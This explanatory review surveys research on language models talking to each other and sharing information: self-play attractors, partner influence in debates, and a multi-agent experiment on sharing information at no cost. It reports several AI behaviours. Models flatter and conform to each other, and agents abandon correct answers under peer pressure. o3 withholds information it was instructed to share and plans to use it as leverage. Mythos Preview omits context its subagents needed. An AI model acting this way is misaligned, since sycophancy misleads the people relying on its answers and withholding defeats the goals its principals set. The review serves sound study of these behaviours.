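By the same reasoning, the subject of these conversations has changed less between model versions than the fall from 72 to under 5 per cent suggests. Mythos Preview most often opens by voicing curiosity about its own experience and asking how the other copy feels, and the uncertainty it expresses is mostly about that experience. At least half of its conversations would probably have counted as being about the nature of its own existence under the 2025 description. The tone and the endings have changed a great deal. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2.

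It is unclear what the newest Claude models do in conversation without a task. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists a section on self-interaction in its contents. Both have sections on the models' apparent welfare and on how well several agents complete a task together, which is a different question.

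### Models from other developers

An informal comparison extended the test to other companies' models. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five opening prompts much like Anthropic's. Each model's conversations followed roughly the same pattern across the five openings. Five openings is a small sample, and the system prompt already tells both copies to help.

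Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 developed a template called a "Growth Contract". One asked the other for its job function and field so that it could tailor the contract, and the other asked for the same details in return. The first replied that it had no job and needed the other copy's details. Eventually, though neither had a career, one of them entered "engineering" as the field and offered four career projects to choose from.

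Changing the instructions only partly helped. When the opening prompt was about climbing, the two copies offered each other training plans and ended up repeating one-line remarks about how gyms grade their routes. When a system prompt banned frameworks, protocols and decision trees, the copies complied at first, but by turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure. They stayed on the subject only when the ban was combined with the climbing prompt. They did so in all three runs, though they still analysed failed moves like engineers.

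Grok drifted into dense strings of invented language. The finished version of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate training versions are public, showed no single pattern, though some of its conversations turned into endless farewells. Versions saved during supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training, got stuck repeating assistant phrases to each other. In one loop, a copy repeated the same message ten times word for word, thanking its partner for the kind offer and saying that it was there to assist.

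Models in these exchanges often offer help, but there is almost never anyone who needs it. In a variation with Grok, one copy played a human user, complained about a spreadsheet and asked how to make pivot tables less painful. This gave the other copy a specific problem to help with, and it answered with concrete steps. The two did not stay on the topic for long, and later drifted into fantasy football and video games with growing excitement.

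### One agent and an operator

Szeider's task-free agents could write to a human operator but had no second model to talk to. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it built philosophical theories about its own nature. The table shows how the runs divided and how often each model wrote to the operator.

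| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories of itself | Messages to the operator, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

The projects could be solitary. In one run, o3, an OpenAI model, chose to work on ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It wrote out the mathematics and a program, then spent its last cycle looking for bugs in code it could not run. Across its three runs, o3 wrote to the operator only about twice.

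A Gemini agent was more talkative. It asked the operator what it was for, and later asked for examples of emergence, the appearance of properties that nobody programmed in. It then predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and it treated the failed prediction as a discovery.

Three runs per model are too few to support Szeider's claim that GPT-5, o3 and Opus behave deterministically. If Opus turned to philosophy only half the time, it would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. Szeider also kept the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, between 0 and 0.2, and this makes repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok ran at zero and showed all three patterns.

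Every message the agents sent was a request for the operator's input, and the agents mostly received help rather than giving it. The operator supplied definitions and examples. When an Opus agent drew a loose connection to Gödel's theorems, the operator questioned it, and the agent admitted that it preferred attractive connections to rigorous ones. Sonnet's 25 or so messages therefore show that it sought out a partner much more often than o3 did, but not that it was more helpful.

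The operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to explore, so almost anything the agent did would have served that purpose. Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to persist beyond its session. This is only mild evidence against conflict, because the agents could act only on their own memory and the message channel.

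### Warmth, joint work, indifference and conflict

Anthropic and Szeider classified topics, endings and projects rather than social stances, so their results allow only a rough estimate of how common each stance is. Warmth is by far the most common, at least in Claude. Anthropic describes the Opus 4 conversations as "universally" enthusiastic, collaborative and warm.

That warmth may not carry over to work. Some of Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview "disrespectful" when it assigned jobs to subagents, the helper agents it starts. It gave orders that could read as shouting, explained trivial things at length and left out context that the subagents needed. In one case it remarked that the emotional register of its own prompts was off, because they kept warning of death and had told a subagent that an earlier one had "died". Anthropic suggests that curt commands may simply be efficient. The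 missing context matters more for social stance than the tone does, because it is more likely to make a subagent fail at its job.

Models sometimes work together briefly. Two copies of Opus 4 sometimes invented a story together, and the Mythos Preview pair wrote their sonnet by building on each other's lines. Once one copy has proposed a poem and the other has agreed, each has a visible aim and a usable line advances it, so this is small-scale cooperation by the definition used here. GPT-5.2's contract is harder to classify. Each copy improved the other's draft, but neither had any use for the document, so the edits were cooperative only if finishing it counts as an aim.

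Indifference is hard to distinguish from having run out of things to say. A model that answers a single emoji with another isn't ignoring a request, because the previous message didn't make one. These reports contain almost no open conflict. The closest case was an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in the informal comparison. One described itself as a tool that is most useful when pointed at a problem, and denied having a secret inner life. The other called the description a deflection, and the denial a way of seeming transparent while controlling the conversation. The first conceded several of the points, and they parted on good terms after a series of empty messages. Anthropic doesn't report any quarrels, but its categories might not have captured them, so rare ones may have occurred.

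Most of the mutual praise is neutral, because the recipient has no goal for it to advance. An act counts as cooperative only if the goal it advances was evident beforehand. The copies may share the aim of having a pleasant or profound conversation, which praise would serve, but the only evidence for that aim is the conversation itself. If researchers inferred two agents' goals from whatever the agents went on to do, every exchange would count as cooperative, and researchers could no longer use the term to tell exchanges apart.

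Another objection is that kind words might benefit a model as they benefit a person. When Opus 4 was shown transcripts of its own conversations, it said that they might be a form of well-being if it has any experience at all. Anthropic treats the question as open, and models' reports about themselves can't settle it, so for now this is a reason to record praise separately rather than count it as help.

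These conversations come closest to a proper test of cooperation when one copy asks the other a question. A copy that asks what its partner's experience is like has said what it wants, and the partner can respond on its next turn. Mythos Preview often asks for an unrehearsed answer, and the partner meets that request by making an honest attempt rather than offering a warm, flattering set piece. By this standard, the Opus 4.5 copy that accused its partner of deflecting may have been more cooperative than the Opus 4 copies that called each other's words perfect.

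The other visible aim appears in the goodbyes. Both copies of Mythos Preview say that they want to stop, but each new farewell prompts another. Neither copy could have ended the conversation, since the program would have asked for the next turn even after a blank message, so their continued replies aren't obstruction. A model could end the conversation only in the version of the experiment that had an exit, and the copies of Opus 4 used that exit after about seven turns.

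## How two models shape each other's stance over a conversation

When two models talk, each reply becomes the other model's next input, so a slight tendency in each reply can build into a strong one. In a deliberately simple, invented version of this process, a number *x* measures how far a reply leans toward some manner, such as solemn praise. Each new reply keeps a share *c* of the lean in the message before it and adds a small lean *b* of its own:

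*x*(next) = *c* × *x*(last) + *b*.

With *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.9, the first three replies lean by 0.02, 0.038 and 0.054. The lean levels off at *b* / (1 − *c*) = 0.2, ten times the lean of the first reply, and is close to that level after 30 replies. It approaches 0.2 from any starting point, so 0.2 is an attractor.

A new request from a person interrupts the process because it carries none of the lean. A different partner can weaken the process. If the leaning model talks to one that has no lean of its own but also keeps 0.9 of what it reads, the leaning model levels off at about 0.105 and its partner at about 0.095. The leaning model reaches only about half its self-play level, and its partner takes on a manner it would never show with a copy of itself.

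### Amplification and its rivals

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander explains Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations by comparing them to an experiment with pictures. When people asked ChatGPT hundreds of times in a row to reproduce an image unchanged, the results drifted into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects a bias toward adding "diversity" that is too small to notice in one picture but accumulates when each output becomes the next input.

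Alexander suggests that Claude's equivalent lean comes from its character. Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie" who also likes to talk about consciousness and bliss. This lean would be undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics. If Alexander is right, the lean should grow gradually, differ between models with different characters, and fade when outside input gives the models something else to discuss.

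Gradual amplification of a slight bias fits the timing of only part of what happened with Opus 4. Its copies usually began discussing consciousness early in the conversation, too soon for a tiny bias to have built up, but they moved from gratitude to cosmic unity gradually. Amplification also explains the increasingly intense language more easily than the silence at the end. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Claude must have countless slight biases, and asked why this one wins. One possible answer is that a bias grows only if the partner passes most of it on. This happens with praise, which invites more praise, but probably not with a fondness for semicolons.

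The same reader offered a simpler explanation for the subject matter: two AI assistants have little to discuss except being AI assistants, which leads to consciousness and then to mysticism. If so, the pattern should disappear in other settings. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the informal comparison in which two copies of GPT-5.2 drew up a "Growth Contract", partly tested this by having one copy of Claude play an office worker with a spreadsheet problem. The conversation still ended in hearts and repeated goodbyes, with the "worker" narrating the laptop closing. The setting seems to have changed what the models talked about more than how they talked, although this was a single conversation.

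What the copies know about each other also matters. A commenter, wyatt_walls, noticed that the copies of Opus 4.5 in the comparison seemed to know immediately that both were AI instances, and asked whether those runs had used the stated system prompt.

In a rival account, nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers built the assistant character from a highly underspecified starting point, and that models fill the gaps partly with whatever people have written about AI. A commenter on *the void* compares this to writing dialogue for an alien. The writer knows the alien's planet and climate but not its favourite video games, so they invent an answer and build on it.

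On this view, a model with a more fully specified character should drift less. Another commenter proposed training a base model on one real person to see whether the oddities shrink. Claude is a difficult case for the theory because it produced the best-known attractor, even though Anthropic has put more thought into its character than most developers put into their models' characters. But an underspecified character and amplification could both play a part. Gaps in the character could determine what a model first improvises, and the exchange could then amplify it.

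According to a third theory, which the informal comparison was meant to test, models in very unfamiliar situations fall back into "base model mode" and repeat scraps of text. If so, the loops should look like raw pre-training material. But in partly trained versions of OLMo, the loops consisted of assistant phrases and changed with the stage of post-training. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five conversations ended in lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am." Post-training is therefore the more likely source of the loops' content.

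Feeding a model's output back into it can produce a loop even when no character is involved. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Ko and Geiping review, had a model paraphrase a text repeatedly, and the output settled into alternating between two versions.

Pairing different models doesn't guarantee a calmer conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 talked to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the two escalated in the same direction, with increasingly ornate talk of "cosmic comedy", according to *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*. In the informal comparison, a Sonnet model and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then pointed out that they were repeating themselves. Grok agreed in the same ceremonial style, and they continued until they were exchanging wave emoji. The simple equation predicts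 this kind of growth when both models lean the same way. It also suggests that pointing out a loop isn't enough to end it, because the warning and the reply become more input of the same kind.

### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping tested partner effects more systematically by recording each model's final stance after it talked with a copy of itself and then with a different model. Their 20 topics ranged from Pokémon GO to the death penalty. The system prompt placed both agents in a "vibrant online discussion forum", and told one that it "intrinsically" believed the case for the proposal and the other that it believed the case against. After a neutral opening message, the agents talked for 20 turns. The seven models were mostly small. To save money, Ko and Geiping ran an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, only with a copy of itself and for only ten turns.

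Software converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar wording and meaning were close together. Subtracting each topic's average embedding made debates on different topics, such as zoos and tax, comparable. A conversation's endpoint is the position of its last reply.

To check that each model had its own region of endpoints, or basin, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score:

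*S*(A) = *d*²(A, B) / *W*(A).

*W*(A) is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their own centre. *d*²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, where B is the model that makes this distance smallest. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a basin is separate from the nearest other basin.

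But the score cannot fall below 1. The distance *d*²(A, B) equals *W*(A) plus the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre, so dividing by *W*(A) gives 1 plus a number that is never negative. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2. Nemotron, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all scored below 2. The nearest rival to each was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were closer on average to the model's centre than the model's own endpoints were.

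Other checks modestly support the idea of model-specific regions. A silhouette score measures how well labels match the clusters in a set of points, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional projection, the score was 0.066 when points were labelled by model and −0.032 when they were labelled by topic, so which model it was predicted the endpoint better than the topic did, but only weakly. Selected debates also returned to similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

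In the most useful control, both copies of a model were neutral "discussants" with no assigned sides. Conversations with the same opening still separated into regions specific to each model, so the roles don't seem to create the pattern, although Ko and Geiping give no separation score for this result. The regions are also broad. Conversations on different topics ended closer together than they began only for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. For the other models, they spread out.

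### Measuring who moves toward whom

Partnerward pull measures how far a model moves from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's. In an invented example with two dimensions instead of 384, model A ends self-play at (0, 0) and model B at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (6, 0). A has moved 3 of the 10 units toward B's self-play endpoint, so its pull is 0.3, and B's is 0.4. A therefore leads by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, a difference that Ko and Geiping call dominance. A has also moved 4 units sideways, which pull does not measure. The models end the debate 5 units apart, compared with 10 in self-play, a contraction of 50 per cent.

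In the real debates, the two models' final positions were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. The gap shrank most between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, by 68.0 per cent, while Grok and Gemini Flash stayed about as far apart as in self-play (−1.3 per cent).

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.266, meaning it moved about a quarter of the way toward its partners' endpoints. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665, or about two-thirds of the way. Haiku clearly led four of its five partners, but its lead over the fifth, Qwen, was only 0.042, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano had just one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its score may partly reflect that pairing. Whether a model leads depends on the partner, since GPT-4o mini led GPT-4.1 nano by 0.364 but followed Haiku by 0.507.

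Random variation can produce some pull even if partners have no effect. If Haiku's self-play debate about zoos happened to end unusually far from Grok's endpoint, a second debate would on average end nearer to it, whoever Haiku was talking to. This bias is larger for models whose endpoints vary more. Ko and Geiping estimated how much sideways drift ordinary variation would produce, and it accounted for most of the total (0.752 of 0.817), but they give no such baseline for pull. Haiku's and GPT-4.1 nano's endpoints vary by fairly similar amounts, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them, though the exact pull values are still hard to interpret.

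Contraction avoids this problem because random variation affects the distance between endpoints in both self-play and mixed-play. However, endpoints can also move closer simply because the two agents were in the same conversation. For example, two agents in one debate about school phone bans may both end up discussing emergency calls, while the self-play debates on the same topic cover other points.

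### Agreement, flattery and opinions on the topic

A judge model also scored the conversational traits of every turn, which gives some indication of what the movement in the embedding space meant. Across all the debates, agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061, and hedging fell from 0.387 to 0.098. Although the agents started with instructions to disagree, many were debating very little by the end.

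The table shows Ko and Geiping's measurements of how much each model changed its partners' behaviour compared with the partners' self-play. Flattery and commentary on the conversation itself are scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Partners' agreement | Partners' flattery | Partners' commentary on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.076 | −0.040 | +0.151 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.039 | +0.116 | +0.021 |
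| GPT-4o mini | +0.060 | +0.080 | −0.002 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.278 | −0.041 | +0.025 |
| Nemotron | +0.167 | −0.020 | +0.035 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.109 | +0.097 | +0.003 |

These averages come from different sets of partners, so small differences between rows mean little. The larger effects are easy to see in the transcripts. In a debate about school phone bans, Haiku asked whether the two agents had "stress-tested" their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began commenting on the conversation too. When Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two models stopped arguing and took turns calling each other's dedication inspiring.

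Ko and Geiping measured the agents' stances, meaning their opinions on the topics, by having each agent rate six statements, such as "I support tuition-free public college", from 1 to 5 after every turn. In mixed-play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutrality, whichever side they had been assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. In self-play without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level and did not grow steadily more extreme. Grok was more supportive, and Haiku settled below the midpoint.

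Some of these shifts could come from the model's own preferences as well as from its partner. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study in which agents in simulated debates tended to conform to their model's social biases whatever perspective they had been assigned. A model assigned to oppose free college that ends up supporting it might have been persuaded, might be agreeing to please its partner, or might be returning to a view that its assigned role had hidden. Comparing the same model's ratings across several partners who argue opposite sides would help separate these explanations.

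### Sycophancy between models

Researchers can tell whether agreement helped when a question has a correct answer. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) formally defines sycophancy between debating agents and proposes ways to measure it. Sycophancy ended disagreement before the group had found the right answer, and made the group less accurate than a single agent working alone. Either the debaters or the judge could cause this failure.

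*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reviews a study in which accuracy fell over successive rounds, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up correct answers under pressure from other agents.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to reduce conformity by adding a prompt that described a payoff for being correct. Agents did not appear to switch from correct to incorrect answers any less often. A sentence in a prompt may be too weak to override a trained habit of agreeing. Another possibility is that the agents were not being sycophantic but were treating their peers' answers as evidence. Such an agent will also switch when its peers disagree with it, and a reminder that correctness counts gives it no reason to stop.

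*The Cost of Consensus* points out that the earlier studies had no control to separate the effect of what peers wrote from the effect of the prompt's structure, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart. Some agents might change their answers whenever they are shown a block of text and asked again, even if the text is irrelevant.

Agents can still benefit from working together despite these failures. Du and colleagues (2024) found that debate can make answers more factual than a single agent's. In such a debate, an agent that has the right answer helps its partners by keeping to it when they disagree.

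Larger groups tend toward consensus for several reasons, which are easy to confuse in simulations. Ko and Geiping's review includes groups of identical models that moved toward agreement through uneven persuasion, to which logical fallacies measurably contributed. It also covers agents that moved toward the scientific consensus, probably because they shared training data, and a proof that models of similar ability converge on the majority opinion. If sycophancy causes the agreement, models should adopt whatever view the rest of the group expresses, whereas shared training should lead them to the same view from very different starting points. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary the initial majority view and include views the models would normally reject.

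### From similar language to help

Ko and Geiping's embeddings show that partners can influence how a model writes, but not whether the model has become more helpful. "I can send you the file now" and "I can't send you the file now" share almost all their words and would probably lie close together in an embedding space, although one offers help and the other refuses it. Opinions can also differ when the language converges, as with Grok, where the supporters' and opponents' replies became similar in the embedding space while their ratings of the topic remained separate.

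The traits are closer to conduct, but they don't show whether it helps or hinders a partner either. Haiku's question about whether the consensus had been tested could help a partner trying to reach a sound conclusion, or delay one trying to draft a policy. Haiku also drew partners toward the language of ending a conversation, which might get two agents out of a pointless loop or end a job before it was finished.

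Each agent's aim in these debates is unclear, so the same turn can count as cooperation or obstruction depending on which part of the prompt a researcher treats as the goal. If the supporter's aim is to win the argument for free college, a concession from the opponent helps and a rebuttal hurts. But the prompt also asked both agents for "thoughtful, insightful, and well-reasoned opinions". If the shared aim is a good discussion, the rebuttal may be the more cooperative reply.

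The debates are also limited as evidence about defaults, because the prompt assigned sides and called for the early rebuttals. The later rise in agreement is slightly better evidence, because the agents moved away from their instructions, but they may have been responding to the request for thoughtful discussion. The neutral discussants had no side to defend, but they talked only to copies of themselves. The only evidence here about different models talking without assigned sides is a few anecdotes, such as the Sonnet and Grok covenant, in which neither model needed anything from the other.

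## Whether models help when helping is free

Most of what researchers know about payoff-neutral help between language models comes from an experiment that Yadav and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. An agent in this experiment lacked four figures and knew which agents held them, so its aim was clear and the holders could help or not. Two models chatting about consciousness or school uniforms have little to give each other by comparison. All the agents in the experiment were instructed to cooperate.

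### The exchange and its ceiling

Ten agents running on the same model work for a fictional company. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as "Q2 sales data", each with a number attached. Every agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send them, message everyone and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory lists who holds what. Each submitted task earns $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

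Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, *R*ᵢ, but it can raise the group's revenue, *W* = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ. To see how little goodwill sharing requires, suppose an agent also gives some weight *λ* to what the others earn:

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + *λ*(*W* − *R*ᵢ).

An agent with any *λ* above zero has a reason to answer every useful request. At zero it is indifferent, and it has a reason to withhold only if *λ* is negative, meaning it prefers the others to earn less. The instruction to maximise the group's revenue amounts to *λ* = 1. Yadav and colleagues call the mismatch between that instruction and a payoff that doesn't reward sharing the "instruction-utility gap".

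The best policy is simple: ask every listed holder for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit a task as soon as it is ready. Since a task then takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, the group can finish about

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks.

A program that followed this policy averaged 204. It slightly exceeded the estimate because pieces spread through the group and later tasks needed fewer requests.

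### Results for eight models

The researchers ran each model five times, and then repeated the experiment with software either asking for every missing piece or answering every request.

| Model | Tasks at baseline (share of ceiling) | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Share of ceiling when software asks | Share of ceiling when software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 (78.9%) | 108.1% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
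| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 (64.7%) | 87.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 (50.4%) | 94.6% | 95.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 (45.8%) | 52.0% | 89.6% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 (38.6%) | 45.4% | 95.1% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 (30.5%) | 65.9% | 67.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 34.4 (16.9%) | 60.1% | 44.6% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 (5.8%) | 77.0% | 11.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

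The two middle columns describe the baseline. "Requests answered" is the number of truthful sends divided by the number of requests, so it can exceed 100 per cent when agents send pieces nobody asked for. "Ready tasks submitted" is the share of tasks that agents submitted, out of those for which they held all four pieces.

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed almost five times as many tasks as o3 under identical instructions, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that capability makes no difference is weaker. Baseline output correlated at 0.16 with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. With only eight models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.61 to 0.78. The suggestion in the paper's title that more capable models cooperate less is based mainly on one pair of models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

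Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why the automated versions are useful. At baseline, its agents reached under a third of the ceiling and answered about two-thirds of requests, which could look like reluctance to share. They reached 86.4 per cent of the ceiling when software made the requests, but only 25.6 per cent when software answered them. The agents shared readily but were poor at asking for what they needed, which their output alone would not have shown.

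The pattern for o3 is the reverse. When software answered every request, o3 reached 94.9 per cent of the ceiling and submitted every task that was ready, so it could follow the rules, identify missing pieces and ask for them. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15.2 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini hold information back even though they understand the task. In their plain-language conference summary, they write that "many refused", which is a strong description of three models out of eight, and the evidence is better for some of the three than for others.

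### Why o3-mini did worse when software asked

Adding requests shouldn't lower output if a model's willingness stays the same. But o3-mini's agents finished 102.8 tasks at baseline and only 35.0 when software sent all the requests. A fixed reluctance to share could keep output low in both versions, as it might for o3, but it can't explain a fall of two-thirds. Something about the automated version must have made o3-mini's agents less willing or less able, and the same is true of GPT-5-mini, whose output halved.

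The number of requests agents had to handle probably doesn't explain the drop in output. Multiplying messages per task by tasks gives a rough total for each version. For o3-mini, the total rose from about 450 messages to about 820, or from two to four for each agent's turn. That is a real increase but not a heavy load, since DeepSeek-R1's agents exchanged about 960 messages at baseline and still finished 93.5 tasks. GPT-5-mini's total hardly changed, from about 830 to 820, yet its output fell by half.

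The direction of causation is also unclear, because the software repeats its requests every round until the piece arrives, so slow answers produce more messages. The message counts may not cover the same things in each version. With software asking, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished almost as many tasks as the perfect policy with about two-fifths as many messages. Message volume may have contributed to o3-mini's fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

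Other figures in the appendix point to a problem besides withholding. When software made the requests, o3-mini agents submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces, down from 95.4 per cent at baseline. Had they submitted all of these, the group would have finished about 58 tasks (35.0 / 0.607), or 28 per cent of the ceiling, and probably more, since each submission brings a new task. The researchers attribute any shortfall in this version to agents withholding, delaying or altering information, but that doesn't explain why agents failed to submit tasks when they had all the pieces.

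When software sends an agent's requests, the agent may lose track of what it is waiting for. At baseline, it sends a request for a piece, sees that request in its history and watches for the reply. With the software, the piece arrives without the agent having requested it. This would explain why the same model submitted every ready task when it sent its own requests. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by having software send the requests and also remind each agent which tasks are ready.

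The response rate doesn't settle the matter either, because an average can't show whether refusals were scattered or persistent. When software made the requests, o3-mini answered 76.5 per cent of them. Suppose each of four missing pieces arrives with that probability in any round, and the software repeats unanswered requests. The full set then takes about 1.9 rounds to arrive instead of one, and the group should still finish about 137 tasks. But if the agents refuse the same pieces every time, most tasks stall permanently and the group finishes only about ten. The observed total was 35, between the two estimates.

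The response rate itself is also hard to trust. The appendix gives o3-mini's rate as 94.6 per cent in one place and 70.5 per cent in another, for the same 20-round set-up and the same average of 102.8 tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini, the two figures are 77.0 and 15.8 per cent. When software answered every request, the rate should have been 100 per cent, but the paper lists 74.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 113.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

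An unanswered request may also be harmless. As copies spread, several agents hold the same piece, and if all of them are asked for it, only one needs to answer. Even the perfect policy has a response rate of only 85 per cent in a game with 20 agents. To find out which agents withheld a piece, researchers would have to follow individual requests and check whether another agent had already supplied it.

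The length of the game matters too. GPT-5-mini answered every request in ten-round games, where it finished 65.8 of a possible 100 tasks, but only 53.5 per cent of requests in 30-round games. It shared everything in the short games, so it isn't generally unwilling to share. In the longer games, its agents may have become more guarded over time or handled the growing record of messages and past actions less well. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate fell from 100 to 86.8 per cent, so length probably has some general effect.

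### Withholding and bargaining

The agents' written reasoning provides more direct evidence of withholding, at least for o3. Every reply had to include a "private_thoughts" field that the other agents could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's entries, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

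The game has no market, but o3 wrote as if it did. It used words such as "leverage" and "trade" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with fewer than two for Sonnet. In one entry it planned to use a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro typically planned to answer requests first to build goodwill.

Keyword searches are crude because they count "I see no reason to withhold this" the same as a plan to withhold. The prompt also asked for the agent's "complete strategy", which may encourage strategic language, and each agent could reread its earlier entries, so one remark about leverage could lead to others. Still, the same searches found nothing for two models given the same prompt, and o3's output was low with or without automated requests. Deliberate withholding is a reasonable reading of o3's behaviour, although the entries may justify choices it had already made.

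By contrast, only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's entries contained withholding language, even though they came from runs that averaged 27.2 tasks, far below its baseline of 102.8. GPT-5-mini, an intermediate case, used such language much less often than o3 but answered a smaller share of requests, so how often a model uses such language is a poor guide to how much it shares.

Bargaining can lower the group's output even when every deal goes through. If all agents wait one round before sending a piece, a task takes three rounds, so each agent slot can finish only six tasks in 20 rounds instead of ten, and the group's maximum falls from 200 tasks to 120. Worse, if two agents each wait for the other to send first, neither gets anything. All ten agents run on the same model, so if one tends to wait, the others do too. o3's 16.9 per cent is its result among its own copies. A single o3 agent among nine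 Gemini agents would probably get its pieces quickly and reduce the group's output much less.

In an example from the appendix, one agent asks for a customer analysis that it needs urgently. The holder confirms that it has the analysis and asks what the first agent can offer in exchange, though no trade is required. The first agent offers a budget and they agree to trade. Under the rule for conditional offers, this counts as cooperation once the holder delivers, but only because the first agent had something to trade.

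Some of the withholding may come from a misunderstanding. One of o3's entries reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders always keep their copies, but the full example prompt in the appendix doesn't include this fact, and it describes the sending action as a way to "transfer" a piece. An agent could notice that pieces it had sent were still in its list, but only if it had sent some. If o3 believed that sending meant giving a piece up, it thought it would lose something by helping. Its conduct would still be obstructive in effect, but the motive would be ordinary self-interest, and the experiment would no longer show a model withholding help that it knew to be free. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that senders keep their copies would be an easy way to test this.

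Withholding information makes sense in real bargaining, where a seller who reveals a car's faults gets a lower price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models to gain more from bargaining made them stronger but less honest bargainers. When both sides had this training, their combined welfare was lower than that of the untrained agents. A model that has learned to withhold information for gain might also withhold it when it has nothing to gain, but it is unknown whether this happened with o3.

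### A bonus, a protocol and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes, each meant to address a different cause. The first was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece an agent shared. The second was a short protocol in the prompt that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The third hid some information from agents, including one another's revenue.

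| Model | Tasks at baseline | With sharing bonus | With protocol | With restricted view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 | 156.8 | 117.1 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 | 128.8 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 | 166.4 | 118.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 | 19.4 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 | 139.8 | 112.2 |
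| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 | 164.8 | 161.8 |

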